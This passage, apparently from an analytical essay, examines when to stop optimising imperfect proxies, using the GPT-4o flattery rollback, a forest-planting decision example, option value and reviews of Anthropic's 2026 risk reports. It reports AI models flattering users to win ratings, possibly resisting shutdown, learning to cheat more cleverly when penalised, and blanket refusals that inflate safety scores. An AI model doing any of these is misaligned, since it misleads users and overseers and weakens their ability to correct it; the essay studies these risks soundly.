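The baseline here was the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI went back to and had also trained on imperfect reward signals. The episode is therefore evidence that one mixture of proxies was worse than another. It doesn't show whether people would have been better off with a model that had no such training, or with no chatbot at all. A model trained only to imitate good answers would be closer to the base policies in earlier sections, but OpenAI was not choosing between that and the update.

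OpenAI also based its verdict on how the model behaved, not on measured effects on users. It decided after two days of watching early use and user feedback. Before the launch, the update had looked like an improvement because its standard evaluations were good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

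OpenAI's user tests were poor at detecting flattery because they tracked much the same thing as the new training signal. They measured thumbs-up ratings, which version people preferred and how people used it, all of which flattery can improve. Kleinberg and colleagues had a more independent check because they could test a model trained on missed court dates against arrests for violent crime. OpenAI's closest equivalent was the opinion of its expert testers, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings.

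## How should one decide when true value is unmeasured and errors may be permanent?

To find out whether optimising a proxy beats the alternatives, people need to measure true utility, or at least something closer to it than the proxy. But they usually use a proxy because nobody can measure true utility. Researchers can build artificial environments in which they define the true reward, or run trials that measure deaths. Most others who optimise a proxy, such as schools and software companies, have to decide with less information. Before OpenAI launched its flattering update, for example, it had little more than some expert testers' impressions to weigh against its users' ratings.

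### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a strategy called "chill optimization", in which people optimise the best proxy they can build and stop if things start to get worse. They then look for a better proxy and begin again. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not how good they are. This may never lead to the best state, or even improve on the starting state, since true utility can fall from the first step, but it should prevent a long decline.

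The first problem is noticing the decline. Suppose a hospital's care improves by 1 point a month, and a monthly survey measures it with a random error of about 5 points. The second result will be lower than the first 44% of the time, so a manager who abandons the current approach at the first fall will probably do so within two months, even though care is improving. If the manager compares each result with the one from a year earlier, fewer than 5% of comparisons will give a false alarm. But if care later starts to fall by a point a month, the manager may miss the decline for some time, because care will stay above its level of a year earlier for nearly six months.

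Optimisation can also corrupt the measure people use to check it. AI companies test whether their models behave as intended, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Keeping one measure out of the target helps, as with the separate exams in the Kenyan trial. Neth adds that optimising several proxies together can help too, though they might all omit a feature that nobody can measure.

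Even a clear decline may have another cause. Neth mentions natural disasters and adversaries, which could make things worse while the optimiser helps, so stopping it would be a mistake. It is also easy to miss real harm and continue when one should stop. At the death rates in the CAST trial, a doctor with 20 patients on the heart rhythm drugs would expect 1.7 deaths, compared with 0.7 if the same patients took a placebo. No doctor could reliably detect that difference among their own patients, many of whom were likely to be very ill anyway. The trial could detect it because it had a large placebo group.

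A delay in noticing harm can cancel the whole benefit of optimising a proxy. In the happiness and beauty example, an efficient robot that starts at (3, 3) raises true utility from 6 to a peak of 6.58, then begins to give up beauty. Suppose it gives up one unit a year. If people notice immediately, they can stop it at the peak. If they notice a year late, they stop it at (4, 2), where true utility is back to 6. If they notice two years late, true utility has fallen to 5.17. A robot that works twice as fast would reach 5.17 after a delay of only one year.

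Finally, people must be able to stop optimising the proxy. Neth notes that governments may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy. AI systems might also resist being switched off, and there is some evidence of this in language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. Neth thinks preventing such resistance is arguably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation. Christiano (2026), who helped to invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, is more pessimistic, arguing in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that shutting down a powerful AI system is harder than it sounds. When developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which also makes it harder to know when to stop.

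### Three options and a forest

If people can't count on noticing a decline in time, they have to decide how hard to optimise before they know how good the proxy is. Suppose an agency uses software to decide what to plant in an old forest. The proxy is how much timber the forest grows, which leaves out soil and wildlife. A strong optimiser would fell the old trees and replant the whole forest with the fastest-growing species. A bounded optimiser would plant that species only in the gaps between old trees, where the agency could remove it later.

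The new species might be harmless, or it might ruin the soil. The table gives the average true utility per decade over a century. In the last two columns, the agency reviews its choice after ten years. If it has planted some of the new species, it knows by then whether the species is harmful.

| Option | Harmless | Ruins the soil | Harmless, with review | Ruins the soil, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
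| Strong optimiser | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bounded optimiser | 70 | 40 | 97 | 49 |
| Status quo | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a review, an agency that starts with the bounded optimiser can switch to the strong one if the species is harmless. It then gets 70 for one decade and 100 for the other nine. If the species is harmful, it gets 40 for one decade, removes the new trees and goes back to 50. An agency that starts with the strong optimiser cannot go back to 50, because the old forest is gone.

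One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Without a review, the status quo is best if the chance that the species is harmless is below a third, the bounded optimiser is best if it is between a third and 57%, and the strong optimiser is best if it is above 57%. With a review, the bounded optimiser is best whenever that chance is between about 2% and 94%. An agency that can review its choice therefore needs only a rough estimate of the chance, which helps because it may have little evidence about it.

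Another rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which requires no probabilities. Without a review, the worst cases are 0, 40 and 50, so the agency should leave the forest alone, even if the chance of harm is one in a million. The review raises the bounded optimiser's worst case to 49, which is still below the 50 from leaving the forest alone. By following this rule, the agency would give up a possible gain of 47 points to avoid a possible loss of 1.

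A third rule also uses no probabilities, but it counts missed gains. It compares the options by the most each could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and the option with the smallest such shortfall is chosen. With a review, the largest shortfall is 50 for both the strong optimiser and the status quo, but only 3 for the bounded optimiser.

### When the worst-case rule forbids everything

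Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Proposition 3) that, in their model, the worst-case rule never allows a robot to run. The person knows only that the robot will raise the proxy, so they have to consider every way it could do so. Suppose the proxy includes happiness but not beauty. The robot could raise happiness at a rate of ε per year while lowering beauty at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, then in a hundredth of a year happiness rises by 0.0001 and beauty falls by 1. However soon the person plans to step in, a small enough ε makes it too late. Switching the robot off immediately guarantees that nothing changes, which is better under this rule than a possible loss.

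A lower bound on beauty limits the damage but doesn't usually change the decision. From (3, 3) with a bound of 0, the worst case is about (3, 0), which is worth 3 instead of 6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". The rule forbids the robot because it could destroy beauty for almost no gain in happiness, which would be strange behaviour for a competent maximiser of happiness. So they assume instead that the robot uses resources efficiently.

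Under this assumption, the person can guarantee that small trades by the robot raise true utility. To do so, they put into the proxy the features that currently add the most true utility per unit of resources, so that each small trade moves resources from less valuable uses to more valuable ones. The guarantee holds only near the state where the person chose the proxy, because the most valuable features change as the world does. If the robot changes the state at a speed of at most v and the person reviews the proxy every t years, the state moves no further than v × t between reviews. If that distance is short enough, true utility rises even in the worst case.

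The agency in the forest example has no such guarantee, since it doesn't know whether planting the new species is a good trade. Neth objects that this is the usual situation. To know which features are most valuable at each moment, someone has to measure a good deal of true utility, and if they can measure every feature, it is unclear why they need a proxy. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the point about speed, because people still need to learn what they can from a review before the robot has gone too far.

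### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, when the benefits of development were uncertain. If people will know more later, developing now gives up the chance to use what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping that chance an option value. Because of it, even someone who doesn't mind risk should be more reluctant to develop than the expected benefits alone would suggest.

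Suppose the forest agency will find out in ten years whether the species is harmful even if it plants nothing, because a neighbouring country is already growing it. If harm and no harm are equally likely, replanting the whole forest now has an expected value of 50 per decade, the same as never replanting. But waiting ten years and then choosing the better option is worth 72.5. Replanting now is better than waiting only if the species has more than a 91% chance of being harmless.

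If the agency could bring the old forest back at any time, replanting now would also be worth 72.5. So the reason to wait is more that the change is permanent than that it is large. Planting in the gaps is worth slightly more than either, at 73, because it brings some of the benefit early and the agency can still undo it.

Christiano similarly argues that AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later. This delays some benefits, but it may be the only way to keep the choice open.

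Moderate optimisation is not always reversible, though. The heart drugs in CAST killed people at ordinary doses. On X, people who went back to the chronological feed would still be following the accounts they found through the algorithm. An organisation that wants to be able to go back needs to limit the kinds of change its system can make, as well as how hard the system optimises. It may also need to keep the people and skills it would rely on if it switched the system off.

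### What caution costs

Waiting preserves the forest agency's options because the old forest stays as it is, but patients' health can worsen while a health service waits. In SPRINT, about 12 more people in every thousand died with the ordinary blood pressure target than with the lower one. A health service that kept the ordinary target until it was certain would have made mistakes as permanent as any caused by overtreatment.

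Precaution can also rule out doing nothing. Suppose the forest agency hears of a beetle that might kill the old trees but would leave the new species alone. If the beetle comes, leaving the forest as it is will be worth 10 and planting in the gaps 30. Without a review, the worst cases are now 0 for the strong optimiser, 30 for the bounded one and 10 for the status quo. The worst-case rule therefore requires the agency to use the bounded optimiser, which it forbade before. This verdict changed only because someone thought of another way for things to go wrong, since the agency has learned nothing new about the software.

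One can imagine a disaster following from any option, including doing nothing. A precautionary rule therefore needs a standard for which disasters to take seriously, and must apply it to both action and inaction. For example, someone who would stop the planting over a vague worry about soil should also accept a vague worry about beetles as reason enough to start it.

Tests of AI systems can make inaction look safer than it is. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example from the AI company Anthropic of a chatbot that refuses every question about suicide. It could do well on a test that counts refusals while failing to direct anyone to help. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it agrees to harmful ones.

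### Who has to make the case?

When the evidence is thin, the decision may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Chesterton's fence and Williamson's presumption in favour of existing arrangements both put the burden on whoever wants a change. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test puts some of it on defenders of the status quo. For example, someone who thinks a hospital should pursue its waiting-time target exactly as hard as it does now has to explain why.

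Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply will lower people's intelligence, so they use a gene therapy that raises it by the same amount. Later the poison disappears. If nobody would then want to lower intelligence to its old level, it is hard to see why the therapy would have been wrong without the poison. One can apply the same test to a target that a hospital adopted to make up for a staff shortage. If nobody would drop the target when the shortage ends, those who would have opposed it in normal times may simply prefer what they are used to. But Bostrom and Ord accept that the burdens and risks of making a change can be good reasons against it.

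Which side is right depends largely on the size of the change. Suppose 100 features matter, and the world gets worse the further it is from its best state, in any direction. A change in a random direction then improves the world with the following probability.

| Size of the change, as a share of the distance to the best state | Chance of an improvement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.6% |

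Biologists use the same geometry to explain why small mutations are more likely to be useful than large ones. A tiny random change is almost as likely to help as to harm, so there is little reason to presume against it, and even a mediocre proxy could make it more likely to help than to harm. A large change is almost certain to do harm unless something guides it very well. So it seems reasonable to require little evidence before a small, reversible step and a great deal before a large or permanent one.

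### From one strength to another

Evidence that a system has beaten its baseline applies only to the optimisation pressure at which people tested it. True utility can rise for a long time before it falls, so a good record may only mean that the system hasn't reached the peak. Neth thinks AI makes this worse because developers already train AI systems with a lot of optimisation pressure and will probably use more, and because a system that the whole planet uses can do more harm than one person with a bad target.

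If a system has run for 1,000 days without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that its risk of one is below 0.3% a day. This record limits the estimated risk of a stronger system only if there is a known connection between the two. For example, a quantilizer that chooses from the best tenth of the old system's actions is at most ten times as likely to cause a disaster. Its risk could still be as high as 3% a day, which would make a disaster within a month more likely than not.

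Anthropic's models are a current example. In August 2026 the company reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Its previous rating had been "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

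A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore no evidence about its aims, and no reason to trust a stronger model trained the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

One approach is to state the limits of a verdict. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier assessment that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models only within a specified scope. Anthropic's February 2026 report, which METR (2026) also reviewed, limited its argument about automated research to Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models.

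A limit like this works only if people can tell when a model has passed it, and that is becoming difficult. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so they no longer distinguish between strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

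Outside reviewers also depend on what the company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

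According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that study found that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, safety depends on how far the robot travels between reviews. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 came out about six months apart, which at the new speed allows about as much change as a full year did before.
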